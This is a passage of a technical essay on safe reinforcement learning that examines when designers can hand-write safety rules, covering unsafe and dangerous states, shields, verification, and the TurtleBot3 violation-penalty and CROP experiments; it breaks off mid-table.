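# Writing safety rules by hand for reinforcement learning: when designers know enough to specify unsafe regions

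## What a designer must know to write a safety rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, which measures how good the result is. For a delivery drone, the state might consist of its position, its speed and the wind. The actions would be the directions it can fly in, and the reward would come on delivery. The dynamics describe how the state changes after each action. They are usually written P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. States, actions, dynamics and rewards make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

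The agent learns a policy, a mapping from observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)], where the factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In most current work the policy is a neural network, so nobody can simply look up what it will do in a given state.

Many of these algorithms are "model-free", meaning that the agent starts with no description of the dynamics and learns what an action does by taking it. This exploration can cause harm. In a doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering*, Fiorino (2026) gives the examples of a driving system that tries manoeuvres which risk collisions and a medical system that tries treatments which hurt patients. An agent can perform badly for much of its training without serious consequences, but, as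 *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) points out, it has to be safe in every training episode. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that even an agent that has stopped exploring and always takes the action it currently rates best may still choose an unsafe one.

Safe reinforcement learning methods try to prevent this, and many begin with a person stating in advance what is unsafe.

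### The assumption and what it bundles together

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, tried on a wheeled robot, that penalises a policy for breaking rules that a person fixed before training. In their section on limitations, Marchesini and colleagues concede that such rules are "challenging to design when considering agents with unknown dynamics". They therefore "assume having access to task-level knowledge to design the hard-coded properties", and add, "In safety-critical contexts, this assumption typically holds." Task-level knowledge is what a designer knows about the task and the machine before training, such as a robot's size and speed.

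This is a large concession, because reinforcement learning is attractive where nobody has a good model. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as well suited to problems that no one can model fully. If designers need to know the dynamics to write safety rules, the claim that they "typically" know them needs some defence. Marchesini and colleagues offer only the remark that the literature on formal verification makes the same assumption.

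Whether the assumption holds depends on which knowledge one has in mind, because "task-level knowledge" covers at least three things that a designer can have separately:

- which outcomes are harmful;
- which actions lead to those outcomes;
- how to recognise the situation from sensor readings.

Knowing which outcomes are harmful is often the easy part of writing a safety rule. For example, a designer doesn't need to understand the physics of flight to know that a drone should not hit a building.

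Knowing which actions lead to harm takes some knowledge of the dynamics. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, a method for retraining a policy without losing its safe behaviour, justify their starting point by saying that engineers "can often specify forbidden state-action pairs" although the dynamics are unknown. Yet their labels for these pairs depend on the dynamics. An action a in state s is labelled 1 exactly when the next state has any chance of being unsafe, that is, when P(s′ ∈ S_u | s, a) > 0, where S_u is the set of unsafe states. An engineer can assign these labels without knowing the probabilities, but must know which states can follow each action. This is easy in the grid worlds where Anisimov and colleagues test their method, since the squares that border a hole are plain to see. For a reactor or a patient, the engineer may not know what can happen next.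 The label also looks only one step ahead, so a permitted action can still lead to a state in which every action is labelled 1.

Recognising the situation is a separate problem. Omi and colleagues say that their approach, like most existing ones, requires prior knowledge about the unsafe elements of an environment, including whether the agent can detect them. In their formalism, the agent uses sensor signals to work out the probability that a state should be labelled "pedestrian". A good rule about pedestrians does not help when that probability is wrong. According to the overview of shields, which are components that block unsafe actions, shields can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

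### Unsafe, dangerous and viable states

A designer can know which states are harmful without knowing which states lead to them. Luo and Ma (2022) make this distinction precise in *Learning Barrier Certificates*. The user specifies an unsafe region, S_unsafe, which is the set of states the agent must never enter. Every state outside it counts as safe. A state s is viable if there is some policy π such that an agent that starts in s and follows π forever never enters S_unsafe. Luo and Ma call a safe state irrecoverable if it is not viable, because the agent will eventually enter S_unsafe whatever it does.

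Luo and Ma work with deterministic dynamics, in which each action has one result. The overview of shields covers the case in which the result also depends on the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or another aircraft. A state is then dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the surroundings can still bring it into the unsafe region. (The overview also counts the unsafe states themselves as dangerous, but here the word means only states that are not yet unsafe.) The dangerous states are exactly the irrecoverable ones when the dynamics are deterministic, but wind or other traffic enlarges the set by adding states from which the agent might escape by luck.

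Suppose a designer defines the unsafe region as "touching the wall". A car one metre from the wall and heading for it at 20 m/s is outside that region, but will hit the wall a twentieth of a second later. To stop in time, it would have to brake at 200 m/s², about twenty times the acceleration of gravity. In general, a car at speed v and distance x from the wall is in a dangerous state when x < v²/(2b), where b is its maximum braking deceleration. At 20 m/s, danger begins 25 metres from the wall if b is 8 m/s², and 50 metres from it if rain halves b. The designer therefore can't derive the dangerous states from a list of unsafe states, even a complete and correct one, without also knowing b.

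During training, the feasible set also matters. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines it as the states from which the agent's present policy will go on satisfying all constraints, and distinguishes it from the safe set, the states that satisfy them now. A state is viable if some policy could avoid harm from it, but feasible only if the agent's present policy does. The car at 60 metres is in a viable state, but if its half-trained policy has not yet learned to brake, it will still hit the wall. According to the paper, neither the dynamics nor the long-run boundary of safety is known at the outset in model-free settings.

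Luo and Ma try to have the agent learn that boundary itself, so that the designer need only list the harms. Their designer writes down S_unsafe and provides an initial policy that is safe but earns almost no reward. The agent then learns a model that predicts, for each state and action, a region that will contain the next state. It also learns a function h, called the barrier certificate, which must be non-negative at the start and negative on every unsafe state. Under the policy, h must never pass from non-negative to negative for any next state that the model allows. If these conditions hold, the agent never leaves the region where h ≥ 0. On simulated tasks with two to four state variables, the method reached good rewards with no violations in training, while earlier methods had hundreds of violations. The designer therefore need not always supply the dynamics. However, the result is for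 very small systems, Luo and Ma say they offer no end-to-end guarantee, and someone still had to supply the safe initial policy.

### Three ways to hand the knowledge over

The least demanding way to tell a learner about safety is a cost signal. An indicator cost c(s, a) is positive when the agent does something unsafe and zero otherwise. Added to the usual objective it gives a constrained Markov decision process, which Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write in the standard way:

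maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

The designer supplies a threshold d and a detector that fires when harm has occurred, such as a bump sensor. The designer does not need to model the dynamics or predict harm.

Because the designer specifies so little, the agent has to learn which states are unsafe by entering them. Luo and Ma point out that methods of this type register the cost only after a violation, so they cannot reach zero violations in training. The methods they tested went through at least 80 unsafe runs on a simple pendulum-balancing task. Marchesini and colleagues add that an indicator gives no information about the area around an unsafe state. A robot that has hit a wall at one spot must hit it at several similar spots before it can estimate future cost well.

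The constraint is also weaker than it looks because it limits an average. Without discounting and with d set to 1, a policy satisfies it by taking no unsafe steps in 99 episodes and 100 in the next. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts such expected constraints with hard ones, which must hold at every time step. Constraints on probability fall between the two. The designer specifies a safe set and a small probability δ with which the agent may leave it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both these constraints and cumulative costs. Someone still has to choose d or δ, and a bump sensor doesn't help decide how many collisions are acceptable.

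A safety property demands more of the designer than an indicator cost does. It is a rule of the form "if the observation lies in this range, do not take this action". Marchesini and colleagues write it as a pair ⟨R, Q⟩. The pre-condition R gives an interval for each input of the policy network, and the post-condition Q names the output that the network must not select. Unlike an indicator cost, a safety property lets the designer measure how badly a policy breaks the rule without any accident occurring. The measure is the violation value, the share of R in which the policy picks the forbidden action, and it falls gradually as the policy improves.

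A property consists of only a few intervals and an action, but writing one takes all three kinds of knowledge. In the car example, the rule might be "if the wall is less than 25 metres away and the speed is between 15 and 20 m/s, do not accelerate". The rule mentions the wall because hitting it is harmful. The 25 metres come from the braking formula, so the rule depends on the dynamics even if the designer didn't think of them that way. The distances are readings from a range sensor, which needs to be accurate. The rule is also too weak, because a car that neither accelerates nor brakes will still roll into the wall, so the designer has to think of forbidding that too. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that corner cases can have more than one action to avoid, which is one reason they keep hand-written properties. They also say it is not uncommon for an agent to reach an unsafe state that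 no pre-condition covers.

The most demanding form of safety rule is a temporal logic formula together with a model of the environment. Temporal logic is a formal language for describing the order of events, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express rules that no fixed set of unsafe states can, because whether a state is unsafe may depend on what the agent did before. In a Minecraft-like world that Omi and colleagues use, touching lava is unsafe until the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench (it can then build a bridge, for instance). The designer must choose a set of labels, attach them to states, write the formula, and provide the dynamics, either as transition probabilities or as a list of possible next states.

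A designer who has a formula and a model can compute a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Of the three forms, only a shield can guarantee safety from the first step of training. The guarantee depends on the model, and according to the overview of shields, if the model wrongly shows a state to be harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. Omi and colleagues keep the specification but do without a model of the dynamics. They turn the specification into a finite-state machine that follows the labels as the agent moves, and they penalise the agent when the machine reaches a point from which the specification can no longer be met. Because the agent is again learning from penalties, they rely on practice in easier tasks to keep the number of violations near the minimum.

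### Checking one decision and checking a whole run

The same divide between rules with and without dynamics reappears after training, when somebody wants to check the finished policy. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sort the available methods by, among other things, how far in time they reach. (Two of the three also worked on the 2023 paper with the assumption.)

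A step-wise method checks single decisions. It takes the trained network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and the policy violates the property if f(x) is in Y for some x in X. In the survey's example, a robot with laser range sensors can go forward, left or right, and the network gives these actions the scores y₀, y₁ and y₂. An obstacle stands directly ahead. X is a small box around the corresponding sensor readings, to allow for noise, and the property is max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which means that left or right must score higher than forward everywhere in the box. The calculation needs no model of the environment. Its worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network, but the tools are mature, and general-purpose neural network verifiers can run the check.

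A multi-step method checks trajectories. For every starting state s₀ in a set X₀, the state s_t must lie outside S_unsafe at every time t ≥ 0. The method verifies the policy and its environment together, so someone must know the dynamics or be able to bound them conservatively. A typical method computes a region that is sure to contain all states reachable after one step, then after two, and so on. Each region is somewhat too large, and the excess grows with the number of steps, so the method may eventually be unable to rule out a collision that could never occur. Marzari and colleagues list only three multi-step methods in their main comparison, against more than a dozen step-wise ones. They also report that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics and uncertainty.

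A policy can pass the check on single decisions and still fail on trajectories. The survey mentions errors that are harmless at each step but add up over a long run. A simpler example is the car that never accelerates within 25 metres of the wall but never brakes either, so it obeys its property at every instant until it crashes. The step-wise check can also report a violation that has no practical meaning, when the policy picks the forbidden action for a combination of sensor readings in X that it would never meet on the road.

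Step-wise checking scales because it leaves out the dynamics, as Marzari and colleagues rightly say, but the designer still has to understand them to write the rule. Somebody has to decide that going forward is wrong in the box X, and if that person misjudges the stopping distance, the verifier will check the policy against the wrong region. The same is true of newer methods that list all the inputs in X for which the policy errs. These methods have become fast by giving up completeness. On LunarLander, a standard simulated landing task, one probabilistic method in the survey recovered about 76% of the unsafe inputs in 12 seconds, and a non-probabilistic method recovered about 75% in 85 seconds. A designer can use the output to retrain a policy where it breaks a rule, but not to find rules that nobody wrote.

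### How often designers have the knowledge

The best general argument for the assumption is that safety-critical industries had to write down which states are unsafe long before anyone proposed a learning agent. OSHA, the US regulator for workplace safety, requires the operators of hazardous chemical processes to record safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions, and to evaluate the consequences of deviations. These records identify unsafe states and contain much of the hazard analysis. Nuclear regulation also separates unsafe from dangerous states, though it doesn't use those terms. Under the federal rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a plant that has a safety limit on some variable must set its automatic protection to correct the situation before the limit is exceeded. Choosing that setting requires knowing how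 fast the variable rises and how fast the protection acts. The figures come from analysis. In an example from a training text of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a safety analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) leads to an operating limit of 1325 psig. For plants like these, it is fair to say that the assumption "typically holds". But engineers have also studied the dynamics of these plants at great expense, and Marchesini and colleagues say that rules are easier to write under that condition.

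The general argument against writing rules by hand is that many other settings have no such file. Fiorino writes that explicit safety constraints are "frequently partially unknown, highly complex, or impractical to define", and that it is often hard to verify that they are correct and complete. Li and colleagues hold that even with dedicated engineering, constraints that reflect all safety requirements are too expensive to construct. They have in mind cases such as an uncomfortable manoeuvre by a self-driving car, where people disagree about what counts as harm, so even the easy part of the knowledge is in doubt. Specifications can also go out of date. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints* objects that most methods fix their constraints at design time and treat them as valid from then on.

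These critics all propose substitutes for hand-written rules. Fiorino trains a filter on safe runs by experts. Li and colleagues show people pairs of runs, ask which is preferable, and have each run marked as safe or unsafe. Both methods assume that people can recognise or demonstrate safe behaviour but cannot write it down as a rule. Both also have weaknesses. Li and colleagues consider expert demonstrations expensive and sometimes infeasible, and they find that the Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model for preferences, underestimates risk. The model ranks runs correctly but makes the spread of costs too symmetrical. Real costs have a long tail, because a robot that has collided once is likely to be in trouble again soon. Their correction pushes the estimated cost of unsafe runs further above the threshold.

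Marchesini and colleagues cite no survey of safety-critical systems to support their "typically", and Fiorino's "frequently" is also a judgement rather than a count. A chemical plant with documented limits and a car whose passengers disagree about comfort can both be safety-critical, so calling a system safety-critical does not show whether its designer knows enough to write a safety rule.

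## A wheeled robot with hand-written rules

Marchesini and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in teaching and research, which had to reach targets without a map. At each step, the robot's policy receives 13 numbers. Eleven are distances that a laser scanner measures in different directions, and the other two are the distance and heading of the target. The policy picks one of a few actions, each combining a forward speed with a turning speed. A conventional navigation program would have a map and much denser sensor data.

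Training takes place in simulation, in a square arena four metres wide, with targets placed at random in free space and a limit of 500 steps per attempt. The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target. On every other step, its reward is the distance it has moved closer to the target, minus a small constant β that penalises detours. In some arenas, a collision ends the attempt. In others, the obstacles show up in the laser readings but the robot can drive through them. Marchesini and colleagues regard these obstacles as the main challenge, because driving through one can earn more reward than going round it. Without a separate safety signal, nothing in the training favours the longer route.

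### Three rules and one measured number

The designers wrote three main rules:

- if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward;
- if there is an obstacle close to the left, do not turn left;
- if there is an obstacle close to the right, do not turn right.

In the notation of pre-conditions and post-conditions, the rule about obstacles in front is:

x₀, …, x₄ ∈ [0, 1] and x₅ ∈ [0, 0.05] and x₆, …, x₁₀ ∈ [0, 1] and x₁₁, x₁₂ ∈ [−1, 1] ⟹ a ≠ 4

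Here x₀ to x₁₀ are the laser distances, scaled between 0 and 1, and x₅ is the distance straight ahead. The target's distance and heading are x₁₁ and x₁₂, and action 4 is the forward movement. The rule restricts x₅ to a narrow interval but lets the other twelve inputs take any value, so it applies regardless of what is to the sides or where the target is. It covers a twentieth of all possible combinations of inputs.

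The value 0.05 comes from a measurement. Marchesini and colleagues explain in a footnote that the robot needs at least this scaled distance to turn at maximum speed and avoid an obstacle in front. The threshold therefore depends on the robot's dynamics, like the 25 metres in the example of the braking car. It combines the effects of the robot's speed, turning circle and body size, and nobody had to model the motors or the grip of the wheels to obtain it. Such a measurement is easy to make on a small, slow robot, and a failed trial does little damage.

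The threshold is reliable only under conditions like those in which it was measured. Some of the training arenas contain cylinders that move towards random positions at constant speed. If a cylinder approaches as fast as the robot drives, the gap closes twice as quickly and the robot needs about twice the distance. No rule over these 13 inputs can account for the cylinder's speed, because a single laser scan contains only distances. The rule also uses only the middle beam, so it may not trigger for an obstacle slightly off-centre that the robot's body would hit.

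Recognising the situation is often a problem of its own, but it is easy here because x₅ is a distance. With a camera, no interval of pixel values means "obstacle close in front". Marchesini and colleagues say rules for images are feasible in principle but need more research. Marzari explains why in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, a doctoral thesis signed in February 2026. Changing a laser reading slightly gives the reading for a slightly different scene, but changing an image's pixels slightly gives a noisy image of the same scene.

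Roboticists often know far more about a robot than its turning distance. *Robot reinforcement learning* (Robohub, 2021), by Puze Liu of the Technical University of Darmstadt and three co-authors, describes robotics as a well-studied problem in which engineers often know a robot's dynamics and its kinematics (how the positions of the joints determine where each part of the robot is). They can therefore write joint limits and collision avoidance as formulas. This supports the claim that designers typically have the knowledge they need, at least for the robot's own body.

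Liu and his co-authors use such formulas to restrict the agent's actions. In their method, ATACOM, a constraint such as "the tip of the arm stays on the table" defines a surface in the space of joint positions. The agent may choose only movements tangent to that surface, which keep it on the surface, just as a point that always moves tangentially to a sphere stays on the sphere. An upper limit q_max on a joint angle q does not define a surface by itself, so the method adds an auxiliary variable s and turns the limit into an equation, for example q + s² = q_max. Because s² is never negative, q can't exceed q_max.

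The method kept violations low in simulated air hockey, with both a simple planar robot and an industrial arm, but it could not eliminate them because real controllers act in discrete steps. For example, a step of length 0.1 along the tangent of a circle of radius 1 ends about 1.005 from the centre, slightly outside the circle. A correction term pulls the robot back after each step. The method is more seriously limited by things the robot does not control. The Robohub article compares this to a prey animal that evades each predator at every step until the group has surrounded it. Similarly, the designers' knowledge of their robot does not cover how the cylinders in the TurtleBot3 arenas move.

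### From a rule to a penalty

ATACOM removes unsafe actions, whereas Marchesini and colleagues leave every action available and charge the policy for breaking the rules. The charge is the violation value, the share of a rule's range in which the policy picks the forbidden action. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced it under the name "violation rate" to evaluate networks for which total reward and success rate were not enough. Marchesini and colleagues made it part of training. At each step, the training program does the following:

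1. It checks whether the current observation lies in the range of any rule. If no rule applies, there is no penalty.
2. For each rule that applies, it draws m random points from the rule's range.
3. It runs the policy network on each point and notes which action gets the highest score.
4. It counts how often that action is the forbidden one and divides by the total number of points.
5. It subtracts this share from the reward.

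Suppose the front beam reads 0.03, so the rule about obstacles in front applies, and the program draws m = 4 points. The scores below are invented, and for simplicity the robot has only three actions.

| Front reading | Score for forward | Score for left | Score for right | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | left |
| 0.04 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | forward (forbidden) |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | right |
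| 0.05 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 | forward (forbidden) |

The network picks forward, the forbidden action, at two of the four points, so the violation value is 2/4 = 0.5. A reward of 0.02 for moving closer to the target would become 0.02 − 0.5 = −0.48. If the network picked forward at only one of the four points later in training, the penalty would fall to 0.25. A collision signal would be zero in both cases, because the robot has not touched anything.

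The penalty depends on what the robot's policy would do anywhere in the range, which may differ from what the robot has just done. In the example, the robot could correctly turn left at 0.03 and still lose half a point.

A drawback of the averaging is that the penalty can be lower when obstacles are close on more sides, because the program divides by the total number of points for all the rules that apply. If a robot is in a corner, with obstacles close in front and to the left, and its policy always drives forward, it breaks the front rule at all four points and the left rule at none. Its violation value is then 4/8 = 0.5. With only the obstacle in front, the same behaviour would give a value of 1.

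Random sampling only estimates the violation value, whereas a verification tool can calculate it exactly. But deciding whether a network breaks a rule anywhere in a range is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Marzari adds that measuring how much of the range is affected is harder still. Marchesini and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten networks saved at random points during training. The verification tool, ProVe, took about 2 minutes 37 seconds on average and found a mean violation of 76.53% over the three rules. Sampling 100 random points gave an estimate of 76.00% in about 0.05 seconds, and sampling 10,000 gave 76.17% in 0.06 seconds. The larger sample took barely longer because a modern computer runs the network on many points in parallel.

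At these speeds, calculating a thousand penalties exactly would take nearly 44 hours, while estimating them would take less than a minute. The estimates are good enough for training, although it is the average estimate that closely matches the average exact value. By ordinary sampling statistics, a single estimate from 100 points at this level is typically off by about four percentage points. The result also shows that half-trained policies are poor, since these networks output the command to drive forward 81% of the time over the range in which an obstacle is close in front.

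### Results in simulation

The experiments compare four algorithms, all based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. Plain PPO gets no safety information. A second version subtracts a penalty from the reward when the robot collides, and a third subtracts the violation value. The fourth, Lagrangian PPO, tries to keep the collision cost below a threshold by giving this cost more weight when it exceeds the threshold and less when it does not. To keep the comparison fair, Marchesini and colleagues set the threshold to the average cost of the version with the collision penalty. They trained each algorithm ten times from different random starts, with fixed obstacles and with moving ones. They had also tried algorithms that estimate the value of each action, but dropped them for the intangible obstacles because PPO did better.

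In training with intangible obstacles, plain PPO reached the most targets and had the highest cost. Lagrangian PPO mostly stayed within its threshold but reached the fewest targets, and with moving obstacles it did not learn to navigate effectively. The violation penalty did about as well as the collision penalty, or slightly better, on targets reached and collisions. Its advantage was modest. Marchesini and colleagues report that by the end of training it had improved on the collision penalty by about 2.2% in one arena and 4.6% in the other, or 1,320 and 2,760 fewer unsafe decisions.

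The difference was larger in an arena that was new to all the policies. The arena was six metres wide and contained fixed and moving obstacles of different shapes, all intangible. The table shows averages and standard deviations for the best policy from each training run. Cost is the number of collisions, and the last column shows cost per target reached.

| Algorithm | Targets reached | Cost | Cost per target |
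| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain PPO | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 5.2 |
| PPO with collision penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 4.0 |
| PPO with violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 7.3 |

The violation penalty cut the cost by about 30% compared with the collision penalty, and the robot reached more targets. Results also varied much less between training runs, which matters when the robot can be trained only once. Lagrangian PPO had practically the same cost but reached only a third as many targets. Plain PPO reached the most targets because it drove through obstacles.

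The best of the four still had more than two collisions for every target. A robot with that record could not work among people, so the experiment is evidence that rules help a learner, but only weak evidence that they make it safe. The numbers also come from simulation. Marchesini and colleagues ran the trained policies on a real TurtleBot3, but present those trials as a video and give no measurements.

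### What the hand-written rules contributed

The hand-written rules left some unsafe states uncovered, so the winning algorithm also generated one property during training. It based this property on the area around an unsafe state that the robot had entered and the action that had led there. The comparison in the unseen arena therefore shows the value of the violation penalty with both sources of rules, but not how much of the benefit came from the designers' rules.

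In another of the 2023 experiments, Marchesini and colleagues compared two versions of the violation penalty in training with fixed obstacles. In the first, the range of a rule had the same width for every input, so the rule covered only targets close to the current one. In the second, the target could be anywhere, because the designers used the simple knowledge that driving at an obstacle is dangerous wherever the robot wants to go. The second version performed better. The first still outperformed the collision penalty, which is encouraging for designers who know roughly where danger lies but cannot describe it precisely.

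There is weaker evidence that training with the rules taught the robot to obey them. Marchesini and colleagues used the exact tool to measure how much the trained networks still broke the three rules. With moving obstacles, plain PPO had violation values of 0.24 for the front rule, 0.36 for the left and 0.40 for the right. With the violation penalty, the values were 0.22, 0.05 and 0.04. Violations of the side rules fell greatly, though the plain collision penalty reduced them almost as much. Violations of the front rule hardly changed. With fixed obstacles, the violation penalty lowered the values only from 0.25, 0.49 and 0.50 to 0.23, 0.46 and 0.42, and each of these differences is smaller than the spread between training runs. In both settings, Lagrangian PPO, which had no access to the rules, broke the front rule less than the policy trained with the violation penalty.

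Marchesini and colleagues give no unit for these values. If they are shares, as in the definition, a value of 0.23 means the finished policy would drive forward in 23% of the range where an obstacle is close in front. If they are percentages, as in the earlier comparison between sampling and exact verification, it would do so in 0.23% of that range. Shares seem more likely, because the half-trained networks broke the rules in about three quarters of the range, and plain PPO, which has no penalty for breaking them, is unlikely to have ended up below 1%. Either way, the trained policies still break the rules somewhere.

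That is possible because a penalty doesn't forbid anything. The agent weighs it against the reward for reaching the target, so breaking the rule can earn a higher total reward if a short cut is good enough. The agent's network and training also limit how well it learns to avoid the penalty. Marchesini and colleagues say it is unclear how to give guarantees for methods of this kind, including their own. They suggest that information from exact verification could one day help to build a shield for the finished robot.

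A more direct use of hand-written rules is to reject every policy that breaks one. Marzari describes such an experiment with a simulated robotic endoscope that has to travel through a colon without pressing on its wall. The designers divided the camera image into a four-by-four grid and used the average brightness of each square as an input. A bright edge of the image means the wall is close on that side, so the four rules forbid steering towards a side where brightness is between 0.8 and 1. The team trained policies with a limit on wall contact, took 300 of the more successful ones, and checked them with an exact verification tool. Only three obeyed all four rules for every input the rules cover, and none of the policies trained without the limit did.

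Exact verification guarantees that those three policies follow the rules as written, a guarantee the TurtleBot3 policies lack. It does not guarantee safety in the colon, because the endoscope may steer into a close but poorly lit wall without breaking a rule. Still, the example shows that designers can sometimes write rules for camera images, provided they know a simple visual sign of danger.

### The 2025 journal version

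Four of the five authors of the journal version are the authors of the 2023 paper. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology*, keep the violation value as a penalty but add a statistical guarantee for the estimate. The corresponding chapter of Marzari's thesis, which builds on the article, gives the derivation. To estimate the true violation value to within an error of θ, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to draw

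m ≥ (3/θ²) · ln(2/δ)

random points. For an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 99%, this comes to about 6,360 points. Solved for θ instead, the formula shows that the 100 points of the fastest estimate guarantee only an error below 0.40 at the same confidence, and 10,000 points an error below 0.04. The bound is deliberately cautious, and the actual errors in the comparison with ProVe were much smaller.

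The guarantee is useful early in training, when policies break rules over large parts of their range, but much less useful at the end, when someone wants to know whether a policy is fit to use. If a policy breaks a rule in one ten-thousandth of its range, a sample of 100 points will miss the problem about 99 times out of 100 and give a violation value of zero. Marzari acknowledges that the number of points needed can become exponential when the violation value is extremely small, and attributes this to the difficulty of the underlying problem. He therefore still uses exact verification on the finished policies.

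The guarantee also bounds only the error in estimating how often a policy would break a rule, not how often the robot will collide. The thesis lists the lack of guarantees on the policy's behaviour during training as an open problem, as Marchesini and colleagues had done in 2023.

The penalty also has a theoretical flaw. In a Markov decision process, the reward should depend only on the current state and action, but the violation value also depends on the policy. Because the policy changes throughout training, the same action in the same state can earn different rewards at different times. A further addition corrects this by including the current action probabilities and the training step in the state, giving the agent information about which stage of its learning a reward belongs to. In the test with fixed obstacles, this version learned more slowly than the simpler, uncorrected one, which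 Marzari kept for the remaining experiments.

The tests in the thesis are also broader. The robot has 22 laser beams, up from 11 in 2023, and the algorithms are compared with two more methods, RCPO and P3O, which also use penalties based on collision costs. The tests include standard simulated benchmarks as well as the navigation arenas. According to Marzari and colleagues, the violation penalty reduces the number of unsafe states that agents enter and performs better than existing methods.

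The most important change is that the main method in the thesis has no hand-written rules, which Marchesini and colleagues had called "still crucial" in 2023. It collects all its rules from the robot's own collisions. Three of the four authors had already argued for this in a companion paper, *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023). They objected that hard-coded properties require task-level knowledge, which they thought made them impractical for some tasks. The thesis extends this objection to the TurtleBot3, even though its designers could measure how much room the robot needs to turn. They wrote 15 rules for an arena with fixed obstacles, but the robot reached more targets and had fewer collisions when it used the rules it had collected.

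## Rules collected from collisions

Marchesini and colleagues assume that designers of safety-critical systems typically know enough to write rules, but their own experiments provide some evidence against this. In one experiment, they counted how many rules applied when the TurtleBot3 got into an unsafe state. With hand-written rules alone, the average was below one, so some unsafe states had no rule. The list was incomplete even though the designers had measured the robot's turning distance and the obstacles in this arena did not move. The researchers therefore had the training program generate an extra rule from each unsafe state.

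Marchesini and colleagues used only generated rules for a simulated drone in a standard benchmark, citing "the challenges of hand-writing properties for the drone". Each rule covered an area of size 0.05 around an unsafe state and forbade actions close to the one that had led there. This version achieved the best balance of reward and cost among the methods they compared, so the violation penalty can work without the knowledge that they assume designers have.

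A week earlier, in the companion paper, Marzari and colleagues had called the use of hand-written rules "intractable" in challenging safety-critical tasks. One reason they give is that the designer needs precise knowledge of the task, such as whether obstacles move and what shape they are, and of the machine, such as its size and speeds. The other is that nobody can write an exhaustive list of rules for a scene that keeps changing. They say rules may be infeasible for a four-legged robot with many joints, for example. They add that earlier studies got by with three to five general rules.

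The second reason is stronger because it applies even to designers who know their machine perfectly. An engineer may know how every joint of a four-legged robot moves and still be unable to list the combinations of angles and speeds that come before a fall.

### How CROP turns a collision into a rule

Marzari and colleagues call their alternative CROP, short for Collection and Refinement of Online Properties. It works as follows:

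1. The robot collides with something, and the simulator returns a positive cost.
2. CROP looks up the observation and the action from the step before the collision. It turns each input x_i into a small interval [x_i − ε, x_i] and creates a rule that forbids the action in that range.
3. It compares the new rule with stored rules that forbid the same action. If two rules are similar, it merges them. Otherwise, it keeps both.
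4. It estimates the violation value for the stored rules and subtracts it from the reward.
5. At the start of the next episode, it deletes all the rules and begins again.

The intervals extend only downwards, which makes sense for distances, since if driving forward caused a collision from a distance of 0.05, it would also cause one from 0.03. Deleting the rules keeps the store small, but it also leaves no list of rules for an engineer to inspect after training.

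CROP merges rules from similar collisions. To judge similarity, it uses an interval ψ of readings that may signal danger ([0, 0.09] in the paper's example) and a threshold β (0.1 in the experiments). Two rules count as different if, for at least one input, one of their two intervals lies inside ψ and the gap between the intervals is larger than β. To merge two similar rules, CROP takes the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds for each input.

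Suppose a robot with five laser beams has collided twice while driving forward. Marzari and colleagues use the merged rule in the last column as an illustration, but the two collisions are invented, and the table leaves out the target's position.

| Beam | First collision | Second collision | Gap | Merged rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₀ | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
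| x₁ | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| x₂ | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| x₃ | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| x₄ | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.70 |

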